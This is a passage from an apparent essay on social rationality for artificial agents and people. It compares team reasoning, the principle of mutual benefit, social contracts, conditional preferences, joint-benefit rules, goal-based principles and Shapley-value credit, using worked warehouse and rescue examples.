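In the first experiment, 81 people, mostly students, made decisions in games presented as realistic stories, with five options per player. Colman and colleagues expected two of the stories to encourage people to think as a group and two others to encourage them to think as individuals. They paid each participant according to one randomly chosen game, £9.48 on average. The second experiment used abstract games with three options and no story. In both experiments, most players preferred the team-reasoning option to the equilibrium option in games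 with the right structure.

Sugden himself was not fully persuaded, and objected in *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory* that the games in the first experiment were "decomposable", meaning that each player's choice adds fixed amounts to both payoffs whatever the other player does. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating always lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Someone who wants a high total will cooperate, and so will a team reasoner, so the first experiment cannot distinguish team reasoning from ordinary concern for others. Sugden thought the second experiment favoured team reasoning over Nash equilibrium, but he found a mixture of team reasoners and cognitive-hierarchy players the most credible explanation.

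Another explanation of the same results is that people project their own choices onto others. Someone who leans towards cooperating expects the other player to lean the same way, and so expects a better result from cooperating. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Team reasoning and collective rationality*, replied that projection fails to predict intuitively compelling choices in simple games where the best outcome for the team is asymmetric. For instance, if one person must hold a ladder while the other climbs it, expecting the other to do whatever you do doesn't help.

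Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory in coordination games that people played only once. Suppose two players win a prize if they pick the same place from a list of three beach resorts and a steelworks. A cognitive-hierarchy player thinks about which place people are inclined to pick and chooses the most popular beach. A team reasoner looks for a rule that would work if both players followed it. "Pick the odd one out" gives a single answer, so she may choose the steelworks, even though nobody would want to go there. One of the paper's two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

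These results make it hard to maintain either that people only ever maximise a utility function over payoffs, however generous that function is, or that they always reason as a team. To predict what people will do in a new coordination problem, a designer would need to allow for both kinds of reasoning.

### The principle of mutual benefit

Sugden has also proposed a moral rule, the principle of mutual benefit, that doesn't require anyone to put a weight on another person's payoff. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2023), in *Voluntary Interaction and the Principle of Mutual Benefit*, apply it to interactions that take place only if everyone agrees to take part. Under it, people who enter such an interaction should behave as participants normally expect, as long as the others do the same.

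Their example is a taxi ride. The passenger can signal or not, and the driver can stop or drive on. If drivers are normally courteous and passengers normally tip courteous drivers, then a passenger who accepts a ride and is treated courteously should tip. She had no duty to take a taxi, however much the driver needed the money, and she has no duty to tip if the driver is rude.

The difference from altruism is clearest when someone can cheat. In the game that Isoni and colleagues analyse, both players decide whether to trade, and if they do, the second player can deal honestly or cheat the first. Suppose the second player gains 3 from an honest trade and 5 from cheating. A selfish second player trades and cheats, while one who follows the principle trades honestly. If an honest trade would instead leave the second player worse off by 1, a selfish one still trades and cheats, but one who follows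 the principle doesn't trade. A sufficiently altruistic one might trade honestly even at that loss, to help the first player. People who follow the principle decide whether to trade out of self-interest, and restrain their self-interest only once they are trading.

Isoni and colleagues ran a laboratory version with only partly enforceable contracts and found strong evidence of this difference between behaviour before and after entry. Their model also implies that outside incentives to deal honestly can make other people more trustworthy by making honest dealing the norm. Some earlier authors had predicted that incentives would instead crowd out moral motives. The experiment showed no sign of either effect. Because Isoni and colleagues refined the model after running the experiment, they treat the results as relevant evidence rather than a direct test.

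The principle can also explain trust that benefits both sides, which is hard to explain with theories based on returning kindness. If the first player expects to gain from trusting the second, trusting is not a sacrifice. In Matthew Rabin's theory of reciprocity, such trust doesn't count as kind, so the second player has no kindness to repay.

Isoni and colleagues accept that their principle can be written as a utility function. Their model subtracts a moral cost from the payoff of a player who cheats, and this cost depends on how many people in the population deal honestly. The function therefore needs information about how the interaction began and what other people normally do, neither of which appears in a table of payoffs.

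The principle covers only the participants. Suppose B lends A the forklift on the usual understanding that A will return it by noon. A then owes it to B to return the forklift on time, but the principle gives A no reason to consider the morning-long delay to C, who never agreed to anything.

### Social contracts that change the payoffs

Another way to get cooperation without changing what agents care about is to change what they receive. Davoust and Rovatsos (2020), in *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, look for rewards and penalties that selfish agents would accept voluntarily. Their social contract has to meet three requirements:

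- Selfish agents choose an outcome as good, by the chosen moral standard, as the best one in the original game.
- The agents redistribute only what their actions produce, so no outsider has to pay.
- Every agent expects to do at least as well as without the contract.

If the moral standard is the total payoff, the contract gives each agent what it would have got without the contract, plus an equal share of the surplus. In the warehouse, a selfish A without a contract borrows the forklift, which gives A, B and C payoffs of 10, 0 and 3. Sharing would produce 4 more in total, so each agent gets an extra 4/3 if they share, for payoffs of about 11.3, 1.3 and 4.3. The contract divides the smaller totals from the other options in the same proportions, so A would get about 9.3 from using only its own equipment and 8.7 from borrowing. A therefore shares, because sharing gives it the highest payoff.

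All three agents do better than they would if A borrowed, but B may object, since it had 4 when A used its own equipment. If A needs B's permission to borrow, the starting point becomes 6, 4 and 4, and an equal division of the surplus gives 7, 5 and 5. Without that requirement, the contract rewards A for being able to take the forklift, and whether the result is fair depends on who had a right to what beforehand.

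Davoust and Rovatsos claim that their construction makes the best joint action a dominant choice in any game, meaning that each agent does best to play its part whatever the others do. This works in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in Hi-Lo. Suppose both players would otherwise choose Low and get 1 each. Choosing High together creates a surplus of 2, so each would get 1 plus half the surplus, or 2, if they matched on High. They would still get 1 each if they matched on Low and nothing if they mismatched. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the players have no new reason to choose High.

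A different contract does solve the problem. If the players' choices don't match, whoever chose Low pays 2 to whoever chose High. High is then worth 2 whatever the other player does, while Low is worth either −2 or 1. Both players therefore choose High, and neither has to pay. So the general claim may still be true, even though the published construction does not establish it.

The results are weaker for other moral standards. Suppose an agent can choose between 10 for itself with nothing for another agent, and 4 for each of them. A standard that gives priority to the worse off favours the equal division. But the first agent won't accept a contract that gives it less than 10, which is the largest total available, so the other agent would still get nothing. Davoust and Rovatsos prove that such games exist for every standard that sometimes prefers a lower total to a higher one. If the agents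 would otherwise fail to maximise the total, a contract can usually use some of the surplus to make the result fairer, but the improvement may be a tiny fraction of what is needed for a fair result.

The agents also need to agree on what would happen without the contract, because that determines what each can demand. If they are all optimistic about how they would do on their own, the surplus may be too small to satisfy everyone. Davoust and Rovatsos think agreement is more realistic for software agents than for people, because software agents could show one another their programs.

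### Stirling's conditional preferences

The engineer Wynn Stirling and his co-authors reject the assumption that each agent starts with fixed preferences. In *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation*, Stirling and Moon call redefining an agent's utilities to make it defer to others "little more than a device to trick individual rationality". They also object that standard game theory lets an agent's ranking depend on what others choose but not on what others prefer. They argue that in a cooperative society, learning what someone else wants can change what we want.

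Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby (2008), in *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, set out four requirements for a society of such agents:

- *Conditional preferences*: an agent or group may base its ranking on what another agent or group prefers.
- *Endogeny*: any preferences that the whole society has must come from interactions among its members, and nobody may impose them from outside.
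- *Framing invariance*: describing the same information in a different order must not change the decision.
- *Social coherence*: nobody should have to sacrifice their own welfare in every situation for the society to benefit.

The second requirement excludes a designer's weighted sum of everyone's payoffs. Archibald and colleagues instead prove that the preferences must combine in the same way as probabilities. Each agent distributes a total of 1 over its options, with larger numbers for options it likes more. The group's utility for a joint choice is then

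p(x, y) = p(x | y) × p(y),

where p(y) is how much one agent likes y, and p(x | y) is how much the other likes x if the first agent favours y. These numbers measure preference, although they follow the arithmetic of probability.

In their example, one agent chooses the model of a car and another chooses the colour. The colour agent gives 0.6 to red and 0.4 to green. If the colour agent favours red, the model agent gives 0.8 to a convertible and 0.2 to a sedan. If the colour agent favours green, the model agent gives 0.3 to a convertible and 0.7 to a sedan.

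| | Red | Green | Total for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Convertible** | 0.8 × 0.6 = **0.48** | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.60 |
| **Sedan** | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.40 |

The group's favourite is a red convertible, and the model agent prefers convertibles overall. If the colour agent instead gave 0.3 to red and 0.7 to green, the model agent's totals would be 0.45 for the convertible and 0.55 for the sedan, so it would prefer the sedan even though its own conditional preferences had not changed.

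Framing invariance is demanding. Dividing the numbers in each row by the row's total describes the same society from the other direction. The colour agent must then give 0.8 to red if the model agent favours the convertible, but only 0.3 if it favours the sedan. A colour agent that likes red equally in both cases violates framing invariance, unless the model agent also ignores the colour. Archibald and colleagues recognise that the requirement can fail when somebody is unwilling to take others into account, but they consider it reasonable for an artificial society designed to cooperate. It is much less plausible for people, who are often influenced by someone they do not influence.

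The method also relies on interpersonal comparisons. Because each agent distributes a total of exactly 1, someone who cares intensely about the colour has no more to distribute than someone who hardly cares. Archibald and colleagues acknowledge that their social utilities, unlike ordinary ones, can't be rescaled or given a new zero point, and that they involve comparisons between agents. The designer therefore has to justify the common scale, just as they would when summing payoffs.

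A defender of the expected-utility rule can object that none of this requires a new kind of preference. We could describe the outcomes in more detail, so that "a convertible when the other agent favours red" and "a convertible when the other agent favours green" are different outcomes with fixed utilities of 0.8 and 0.3. The model agent's total for the convertible, 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, is then the convertible's expected utility if the model agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the other agent favours red.

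The objection is correct about what a utility function can represent. But Stirling and Moon also argue on practical grounds that an agent in a large group may be unable to rank every combination of everyone's choices, and may care only about the agents closest to it. A designer can then specify a few local dependencies and calculate the rest, which may be easier than writing one enormous utility function.

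Conditional preferences still don't explain the choice in Hi-Lo. Suppose A fully prefers whichever option B favours. If B gives 2/3 to High and 1/3 to Low, the group's utility is 2/3 for both choosing High and 1/3 for both choosing Low, so they choose High. But B only wants to match A, preferably on High, and has no reason to favour High before considering what A will do. The designer has to supply B's weights, and giving 1/3 to High and 2/3 to Low would make both agents choose Low.

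## Explicit social rules and the measure of joint benefit

An explicit social rule makes the effects on others a separate input to a decision. Jennings and Campos (1997) proposed such a rule for artificial agents, the principle of social rationality, in *Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents*. Which actions it allows depends on what counts as joint benefit and joint loss.

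### The social level

Newell's goal-based rule was part of a theory about the different levels at which engineers can describe the same computer. At the symbol level, they describe the data a program stores and the operations it performs on them. At the *knowledge level*, they describe only an agent's goals, knowledge and available actions.

Jennings and Campos added a *social level* immediately above the knowledge level. It covers cooperation, coordination, conflict and competition, and lets an analyst study a group of agents without examining how each one works inside. They wanted a new rule for this level because they thought Newell's rule goes wrong when an agent's interests conflict with its society's, as when the rule lets A borrow B's forklift.

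They also listed the concepts that a responsible society needs at a minimum:

- *Acquaintance*: the society contains other members.
- *Influence*: members can affect one another.
- *Rights and duties*: a member can expect certain things from the others, and the society expects certain things from it.

A needs the first two to notice that borrowing stops B's work. Rights and duties could give B a say over its forklift and require A to ask first.

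Newell later described a "social band" above the level of individual rationality, though he admitted the idea was not clearly defined. He doubted that a group could ever gather all the information relevant to a goal, or act as a single body of knowledge. The principle of social rationality avoids part of this problem because each agent applies it alone, but the agent still has to know how its action would affect everyone else.

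### What the principle permits

David and colleagues quote the principle that if "a member of a responsible society" can perform "an action whose joint benefit is ...", that member "may select that action".

Newell had written that an agent *will* select an action that leads to one of its goals. "May" is weaker, because an agent can satisfy the principle without ever doing what it permits. The principle also doesn't forbid anything, because it permits an agent to act in one case without ruling out action in others. To stop A from borrowing, we have to read "if" as "only if".

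We also need to know what the benefits and losses are measured against. Let b be a baseline option and count each agent once. For an action a,

joint benefit = Σ max(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b), 0) and joint loss = Σ max(uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(a), 0),

where both sums run over all the agents, including the one that is choosing. The first adds up the gains of those who do better than under the baseline, and the second adds up the losses of those who do worse. These are the results for the warehouse:

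| Baseline | Action | Joint benefit | Joint loss | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Borrow | 4 | 5 | No |
| Keep | Share | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Borrow | Keep | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Borrow | Share | 9 | 5 | Yes |
| Share | Keep | 1 | 4 | No |
| Share | Borrow | 5 | 9 | No |

An action passes exactly when its total payoff is higher than the baseline's. So if A would otherwise borrow, it may keep to its own equipment, even though sharing would give the group 3 more points. If A could keep reconsidering, it would move from borrowing to keeping to its own equipment, then to sharing, and stop there. But A has only one lorry to empty today, so it chooses only once and may not reach sharing.

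Leaving out the baseline doesn't help, because the result then depends on where we set the zero on each person's scale. The payoffs in the original table are all zero or more, so if we treat them as benefits, there are no losses and every option passes. If we subtract 20 from each of B's payoffs, which only moves the zero on B's scale, B has a large loss under every option and every option fails. With a baseline, the 20 cancels out because we count only differences from the baseline payoff.

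The word "may" makes the choice of baseline even more important. Suppose A cares only about its own payoff and may either stay with the baseline or choose an action that passes. A then does whichever of the three baselines the designer chose. If the baseline is keeping, A can keep for 6 or share for 5, so it keeps. If the baseline is borrowing, A borrows. If the baseline is sharing, nothing else passes, so A has to share.

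A designer could instead compare each action's total payoff with the highest total among its alternatives. Only sharing would then pass. If the designer also replaced "may" with "must", the principle would require maximising the total payoff, except that if two options tied for the highest total, neither would pass.

The comparison leaves out rights, although Jennings and Campos had included them among the concepts a society needs. If borrowing gave A 12 points instead of 10, it would pass against the baseline of keeping, with a benefit of 6 and a loss of 5. A could then take B's forklift without asking. To protect B's claim to the forklift, the designer would have to add a separate limit, such as removing borrowing from A's options unless B agrees.

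### Helpful and cooperative agents

Agents that follow the same principle can have quite different characters. Kalenka and Jennings (1999), in *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents*, examined various decision functions because each affects the success of the agent and of the whole system differently. They illustrated their own version of a socially responsible principle with agents that unload lorries at a warehouse. Hogg and Jennings report that the attitudes Kalenka and Jennings described include helpfulness and cooperativity.

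Such attitudes differ in how they treat the agent's own gain and the gain to others. In the invented warehouse, A gets 1 point less by sharing than by keeping, and the others gain 4. An agent that adds up all the gains and losses will share. One that helps others only when it loses nothing will not, nor will one that helps only when it gains. If B gave A 2 points in return for sharing, the payoffs would be 7, 5 and 5. A, B and the third agent would then all be better off than under keeping, so even an agent that helps only when it gains would share.

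Joint benefit can't represent some attitudes towards others, such as envy. Hogg and Jennings mention work by the computer scientist Brainov, who distinguished altruistic and self-interested agents from envious ones, which do consider others but in a negative sense. An envious agent treats B's gain as a reason against an action, but joint benefit counts all gains in an action's favour.

Hogg and Jennings criticized Kalenka and Jennings's framework for omitting the limits on an agent's time and computing power, and for giving no guidance to an agent that belongs to several groups at once. The second omission can change a decision. Suppose A and C also form a loading team. The team's combined payoff is 10 from keeping, 13 from borrowing and 10 from sharing, so borrowing is best for the team even though it is the worst of the three for the warehouse as a whole. A cannot work out the joint benefit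 until someone decides which group it should consider.

### When the agent's own gain enters twice

The formula for joint benefit above counts A once, but verbal descriptions are often less clear. According to David and colleagues, joint benefit combines the benefit to the individual with the benefit to the overall system. In *Socially Rational Agents*, Hogg and Jennings (1997) called for balancing the individual's needs with those of the overall system. Neither description makes clear whether the overall system includes the individual.

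If it doesn't, adding the two gives the ordinary total. If it does, A's payoff enters once on its own and again as part of the system:

| Option | A's payoff | Payoff of the system, including A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to its own equipment | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Borrow B's forklift | 10 | 13 | **23** |
| Share one forklift | 5 | 17 | 22 |

Borrowing now ranks first, although it has the lowest total payoff. The sums are the same as those C's affection for A produced earlier, but here no one cares about anyone else, and the sums result from the designer counting part of the total twice.

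The sum equals 2 × (A's payoff) + (B's payoff) + (C's payoff), so A gives its own payoff twice the weight of anyone else's. In the weighted sum used earlier, this corresponds to w = 2/3, just above the value of about 0.64 at which A switches from sharing to borrowing. The mistake also lets borrowing pass the test against a baseline, because A's gain of 4 compared with keeping counts as 8 and outweighs the others' loss of 5.

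It isn't always wrong for an agent to give its own payoff extra weight. Many people think they may favour themselves to some extent, and A's owner might want A to do the same. But the designer should then choose the weight deliberately and shouldn't describe the result as counting everyone equally.

The distortion is larger if the designer measures the system by its average payoff instead of its total. Adding A's payoff to the average for three agents gives A a weight of 4/3 and each of the others a weight of 1/3, a ratio of 4 to 1. With a hundred agents, the ratio is 101 to 1. If the designer uses the total, the ratio is 2 to 1 for a group of any size.

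Changing the weights on the two parts can hide the problem without removing it. Let λ be the weight on A's own payoff and μ the weight on a system that includes A. Then

λ × u_A + μ × (u_A + u_B + u_C) = (λ + μ) × u_A + μ × (u_B + u_C).

An agent with λ = μ gives itself twice as much weight as it gives others. An agent with λ = 0 is impartial rather than selfless, so it would refuse to lose 5 points for B to gain 4, which a selfless agent would accept. No values of λ and μ that are zero or more make the agent give others more weight than itself.

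The formula that Hogg and Jennings used for their simulated fire chiefs avoids all this because its social part covers only the *other* agents. For A, it is

W = λ × u_A + μ × (u′_B + u′_C),

where u′_B and u′_C are A's estimates of the others' utilities. If the estimates are correct and the weights are equal, A ranks the options by their total payoff.

A designer could still count an agent's own payoff twice by accident. Hogg and Jennings judge the performance of the whole system by the land lost in the entire park, including the deciding chief's own area. That is sensible for evaluating a simulation, but using the same figure as the social part of a chief's formula would count the chief's own land twice. When only a system-wide figure is available, the agent can subtract its own payoff from it first.

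Another method gives the group its own utility function. According to Hogg and Jennings, Guido Boella, Rossana Damiano and Leonardo Lesmo assume that all members of the group share this function and that each believes the others know it too. Each agent decides whether to serve the group or its own goals by combining the group's utility with its other preferences in a weighted sum.

The other preferences can be personal interests unrelated to the group's activity, and keeping them separate prevents double counting. Suppose A wants to finish early to get to an evening class. If the group's utility covers only the work in the warehouse, A can add the value of the class. But if the group's utility includes A's 10 points from borrowing, and those points already include the value of the class, adding the class would count it twice.

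### Separate terms and a single utility function

Hogg and Jennings accept that a single "amorphous" utility function could make agents work well together, but they object on practical grounds that it hides an agent's reasoning from its designer.

Suppose A's designer intended the weights to be equal, but A borrows the forklift anyway. One possible cause is that the weight on A's own payoff is 0.7 instead of 0.5, so that borrowing scores 7.9 and sharing 7.1. Another is that the weights are right but A wrongly believes that B would still get 5 points without its forklift, so that borrowing scores 9 and sharing 8.5. The designer should correct the weight in the first case and A's beliefs about B in the second. The designer could tell which correction was needed from the separate terms, but not from the final scores alone.

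Separate terms also let an agent adjust its social reasoning. In 2001, Hogg and Jennings added a controller above each fire chief's decision rule. It takes into account how many bulldozers the chief has, the wind and other conditions, how dangerous the fire is (based on its initial size and expected growth rate), and which colleagues the chief has already asked for help. The controller then sets how much weight the chief gives to others, which colleagues to ask, and whose utilities to calculate. A chief can save time on a fast-growing fire by considering only a few colleagues.

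Leaving a colleague out of the calculation saves time, but it has the same effect as giving that colleague no weight. If A left B out, A would borrow the forklift, because borrowing has the highest combined payoff for A and C. The designer could see that B was missing from the sum, but B would still lose its day's work.

The rule of Hogg and Jennings is a weighted sum. For any fixed weights, an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function equals W makes the same choices. A designer can also write a utility function as a sum of labelled terms, and can inspect or change each one. Transparency is therefore a good reason to organise an agent's utility function clearly, but the argument from transparency doesn't show that agents need a different theory of choice.

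A controller that changes the weights complicates the comparison. A might share on a quiet day and borrow on a busy one, even though the payoffs are the same. To represent this with a single fixed utility function, we would have to treat how busy A was as part of the outcome.

The permission in Jennings and Campos's principle is harder to reproduce with a utility function. If A is self-interested and may stay with the baseline, it keeps, borrows or shares depending on which option is the baseline. Because the payoffs don't change, no utility function that depends only on payoffs can produce all three choices. An explicit social rule can therefore produce a pattern of choices that a sum of payoffs cannot, but here that flexibility comes from the baseline, which the principle doesn't specify.

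### Objections to a rule about utility

David and colleagues agree that there is a social level above the knowledge level, but they think a rule at that level should be about goals. They argue that a rule about utility reintroduces details of calculation that don't belong there.

This seems too strong. The principle of social rationality specifies which actions an agent may select but, like Newell's rule, leaves open how the agent finds out whether an action qualifies. David and colleagues also describe the principle as a hard-wired goal of maximising utility, but its wording requires only that joint benefit be greater than joint loss, and an action can meet that condition without being the best one available.

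One of their four more specific objections is that performance isn't only a matter of utility, because a system that fails to complete its goals has performed badly. For example, a warehouse would have failed if everyone had a pleasant day but the lorry was still full. This is a fair warning about careless measures of payoff, but a designer who wants the lorry emptied can answer it by making the payoffs low when it isn't.

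Another objection is computational. David and colleagues think that in a very large society, such as the one they expected the internet to become, it is easier to find an action that helps many other agents reach their goals than one that maximises those agents' utility. However, they concede that reasoning about which goals to adopt or delegate is also computationally complex, so changing from utility to goals may only replace one hard computation with another.

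They next object that the principle prescribes actions, so an agent can't break it for the sake of a competing goal. They mention large companies that buy or found a newspaper at a loss for prestige. An agent that treated a norm as one of its goals could weigh it against other goals, and someone studying the system could represent agents that break norms as well as agents that follow them. But prestige can be part of a company's utility, just as concern for others can. The objection also applies only if we read the principle as forbidding everything it doesn't permit.

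The last objection is about organisations. David and colleagues ask how an agent could acquire benevolence from outside if joint utility is the only basis for helping others. They would prefer maximising joint utility to be one goal among others, which could become active when needed.

They add that an agent which adopts another's goal can't assume that the other wants to maximise utility. Even if the other does, two differently built agents may choose different actions when they try to maximise it. This is a problem for the builder of an agent A that calculates joint benefit, because A has to estimate what another agent, B, would gain or lose from every option. B could simply tell A its goal, such as finishing a delivery today.

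### Five principles about goals

David and colleagues propose five principles in place of the comparison of benefits and losses. Applied to A and B, they are as follows:

- **P1**: If A knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its own goals, it may select that action.
- **P2**: If A knows that one of its goals makes it dependent on B, it may adopt a goal of B's.
- **P3**: If A knows that B believes one of A's actions will lead to one of A's own goals, it may select that action.
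- **P4**: If A knows that one of its actions will lead to a goal of B's, it may adopt that goal.
- **P5**: If A knows that B wants it to select one of its actions, it may select that action.

P1 is a weaker version of Newell's rule, with "may" in place of "will". P2 lets A help B in order to get something in return. Suppose A needs B to sign for a delivery, and B wants a clear floor. Under P2, A may adopt a clear floor as one of A's own goals, so P1 permits any action that A knows will achieve it.

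P3 is useful when A and B have different beliefs. B may think that moving some crates will clear the floor, while A doubts it. P3 allows A to move them anyway, which makes sense if A mainly wants B to be satisfied and sign.

Under P4, A can help B without needing anything from B, but A still judges for itself whether its action will work. Under P5, A does what B wants without considering why. An agent that follows only P1, P2 and P3 is rational but not benevolent. One that follows P1 and P4 is benevolent, and one that follows only P5 is what David and colleagues call a pure slave.

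In their view, a responsible agent should follow as many of the principles as its resources allow. If it has nothing to spare after pursuing its own goals, it should follow only the first three. A designer can decide in advance which principles an agent follows, or let the agent switch between them as its circumstances change.

David and colleagues assume that agents never conflict, so any effect one agent's actions have on another's goals is helpful. They state that harmful effects would require further principles. In the warehouse, A's goal might be to have an empty lorry by evening and B's to finish its own work today. Borrowing B's forklift could then harm B's goal, but P1 permits A to borrow it and none of the other principles forbids it.

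An agent that tries to act on as many principles as possible will share rather than borrow. Only P1 supports borrowing. Sharing leads to B's goal as well as A's, so P1 and P4 support it, and P5 does too if B wants A to share.

Suppose that a fourth agent, D, is waiting for the loading bay and asks A to borrow the forklift and finish early. Borrowing leads to A's goal and D's goal, and it is what D wants, so P1, P4 and P5 support it. The same three principles support sharing, because of B. The two options tie, and B's lost day of work doesn't count against borrowing.

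We could add a principle that forbids actions that defeat another agent's goal. A would then have no permissible action, because borrowing defeats B's goal and both sharing and keeping leave D waiting. A could instead count the goals that each action achieves, but borrowing achieves A's and D's while sharing achieves A's and B's, which is another tie. Counting goals is also a sum that gives every goal the same weight, so it treats a short wait for the loading bay as equal to a lost day of work.

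To do better, A has to know how much each goal matters, which requires the interpersonal comparisons that goals seemed to make unnecessary. David and colleagues' principles leave room for such comparisons, because they don't determine which permitted action an agent should choose and they let it choose by maximising utility. A could therefore use the goals of B and D to find the options worth considering, and then compare the joint benefit and joint loss of each, though it would still need to assign numbers to D's wait and B's lost day.

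## Crediting a gain that several agents produce together

Even with a number for every goal, A may not know how much of a gain to attribute to its own action. Many gains depend on several agents, and it may be true of each agent that there would have been no gain without its action.

### Many beneficiaries and many producers

Suppose a new loading ramp would be worth 3 points to A, 4 to B and 5 to C. The ramp is a *public good*, because one agent's use of it leaves just as much for the others and nobody can easily keep the others off it. Its total worth is 12 points, and this sum counts nothing twice because each figure is a separate agent's gain. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that the efficient amount of a public good depends on this kind of sum. A little more of the good is worth having as long as its combined benefit to everyone exceeds the extra cost. If the ramp costs 10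 points, the group should build it, although no agent would gain enough to justify building it alone.

In this example, which ignores the cost, A has to pour the concrete for the ramp and B has to build the frame, and neither part is any use alone. If A takes credit for all 12 points because there would be no ramp without its concrete, B can take credit for the same 12 because of its frame. These credits add up to 24 points, but the ramp is worth only 12. Each point goes to one beneficiary but depends on both producers, so adding up credit by producer counts it twice.

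### Three measures of credit

Write v(S) for the gain that a group S of agents can secure without help from outsiders, and N for the whole group, with n members. Agent i's *marginal contribution* is what the group has with i minus what it would have without i:

marginal contribution = v(N) − v(N without i).

An *equal share* is v(N)/n. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is an average of marginal contributions. Imagine the agents joining one at a time, and credit each with what it adds when it joins. Averaging over every possible order gives

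φᵢ = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all the groups S that leave i out, and s is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

C adds nothing to any group, so only the order of A and B matters for the ramp. Whichever of them comes later completes the ramp and adds 12, so each averages 6.

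| | Marginal contribution | Equal share | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | **24** | 12 | 12 |

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) lists the properties that together single out the Shapley formula. The agents' credits add up to the total gain, interchangeable agents get the same credit, and an agent that never adds anything gets none. An agent's credits for two steps of a project also add up to its credit for the whole project.

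In one of Sempere's examples, a charity has a post that produces 100 units of good when filled, and three equally qualified applicants would otherwise be idle. The charity's marginal contribution is 100 and each applicant's is 0, because another applicant could fill the post. The Shapley values, which average what each party adds over every order in which the four could join, are 75 for the charity and about 8.3 for each applicant. The charity adds nothing in the quarter of orders where it joins first, and 100 in the rest.

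People disagree about whether the Shapley value is the right way to divide credit. The forum post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls it "indisputably correct" for cases of cooperation. Weitze (2025) argues in *Causal Attribution Bounds* that advertisers who want to know how much each advertisement contributed to a campaign have no agreed quantity to estimate, so rival methods contradict one another. He says the same of economists who want to know how much each policy in a bundle contributed. The choice of measure depends partly on what the credit is for, and a method can divide a gain fairly and still lead to bad decisions.

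### Jobs that need everyone

Suppose A could do another job worth 8 points instead of pouring concrete, while B has nothing else to do. If A compares those 8 points with its Shapley credit of 6, it leaves. B can't finish the ramp alone, so the group's total falls from 12 to 8. If A instead uses its marginal contribution of 12, it stays. The two agents' marginal contributions add up to twice the value of the ramp, but A still makes the right choice by using its own, as long as B is going to build the frame.

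Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives a case with higher stakes. Rising water has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that can save them. Only four people can come, and one of them could instead save fifty others alone elsewhere. On what Parfit calls the *share-of-the-total view*, the good each rescuer does is an equal share of the lives saved, here 25. This view implies that the rescuer would do better to save the fifty, even though the hundred miners would then die.

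Parfit tries to repair the view by adding to the rescuer's share whatever increase he causes in the shares of the others. The other three save nobody without him and get credit for 25 lives each with him, so his credit is 25 + 75 = 100. That gives the right answer, but each of the four now gets credit for all hundred lives, so the credits are no longer shares. Parfit sees no objection to this, since each does save a hundred lives with the help of the others. His own, simpler principle is that the act that benefits people most is the one whose consequence is that people benefit most.

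A defender of the Shapley value can reply that the calculation for the ramp left out A's option of earning 8 points elsewhere. With that option included, a group containing only A is worth 8, not 0. A's Shapley value is then ½ × 8 + ½ × 12 = 10, and B's is ½ × 0 + ½ × (12 − 8) = 2. The credits still add up to 12, and A's is now larger than the 8 it could earn elsewhere. The same correction raises the credit of the rescuer who could save fifty from 25 to 62.5.

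Sempere includes outside options in this way. In one example, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. Measured in dollars' worth of bednets, the marginal contributions are $1.2 million for the Against Malaria Foundation and $400,000 for the Gates Foundation, which together exceed the $1.4 million total. Their Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000, which sum to the total.

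The correction works, but it makes the Shapley value less useful for deciding what to do. To calculate A's 10 points, we had to know that building the ramp is the best A and B can do together. The Shapley value divides the gain from the best plan after someone has found that plan, and A's share is 10 whatever A then does.

### Jobs with an agent to spare

Suppose that moving a crate is worth 12 points, that any two of three agents can move it, and that all three turn up. Each agent's marginal contribution is 0, because the other two could move the crate on their own. Each agent's Shapley value is 4, because the second agent to join adds all 12 points and each agent is second in a third of the possible joining orders.

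Suppose each agent could instead do another job worth 3 points. All three would stay with the crate if they compared 3 with their Shapley value of 4, but they would all leave if they compared it with their marginal contribution of 0.

| Agents that leave | From the crate | From other jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| One | 12 | 3 | **15** |
| Two | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Three | 0 | 9 | 9 |

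The marginal figure is correct for any one agent while the other two stay, and one departure raises the total to 15. But if all three leave at once, each relying on the others to stay, the total falls to 9. Including the outside jobs in the Shapley calculation gives each agent 5, which adds up to 15 but doesn't show which agent should leave. Team reasoning doesn't show this either, because three plans are equally good.

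If A doesn't know what the others will do, it can assign each of them a probability q of leaving. A's staying matters only if exactly one of the others stays, so its expected marginal contribution is 12 × 2q(1 − q). This equals the 3 points from the other job when q is about 0.15. If all three agents leave with that probability, the expected total is about 12.6, barely more than if all stayed. To get 15 reliably, they have to agree on who leaves.

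Parfit's other rescue case avoids this problem by fixing what the others will do. Four people on the platform are enough to save the 100 miners, and a fifth, who knows that the other four will save them anyway, can either join them or save ten people elsewhere. On the share-of-the-total view he should join them, because his equal share would be 20 lives, and ten people die needlessly. If he subtracts the reduction he causes in the other four shares, from 25 lives each to 20, or 20 lives in total, his credit for joining is 20 − 20 = 0, and he goes to save the ten.

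### Harm and help that no single act changes

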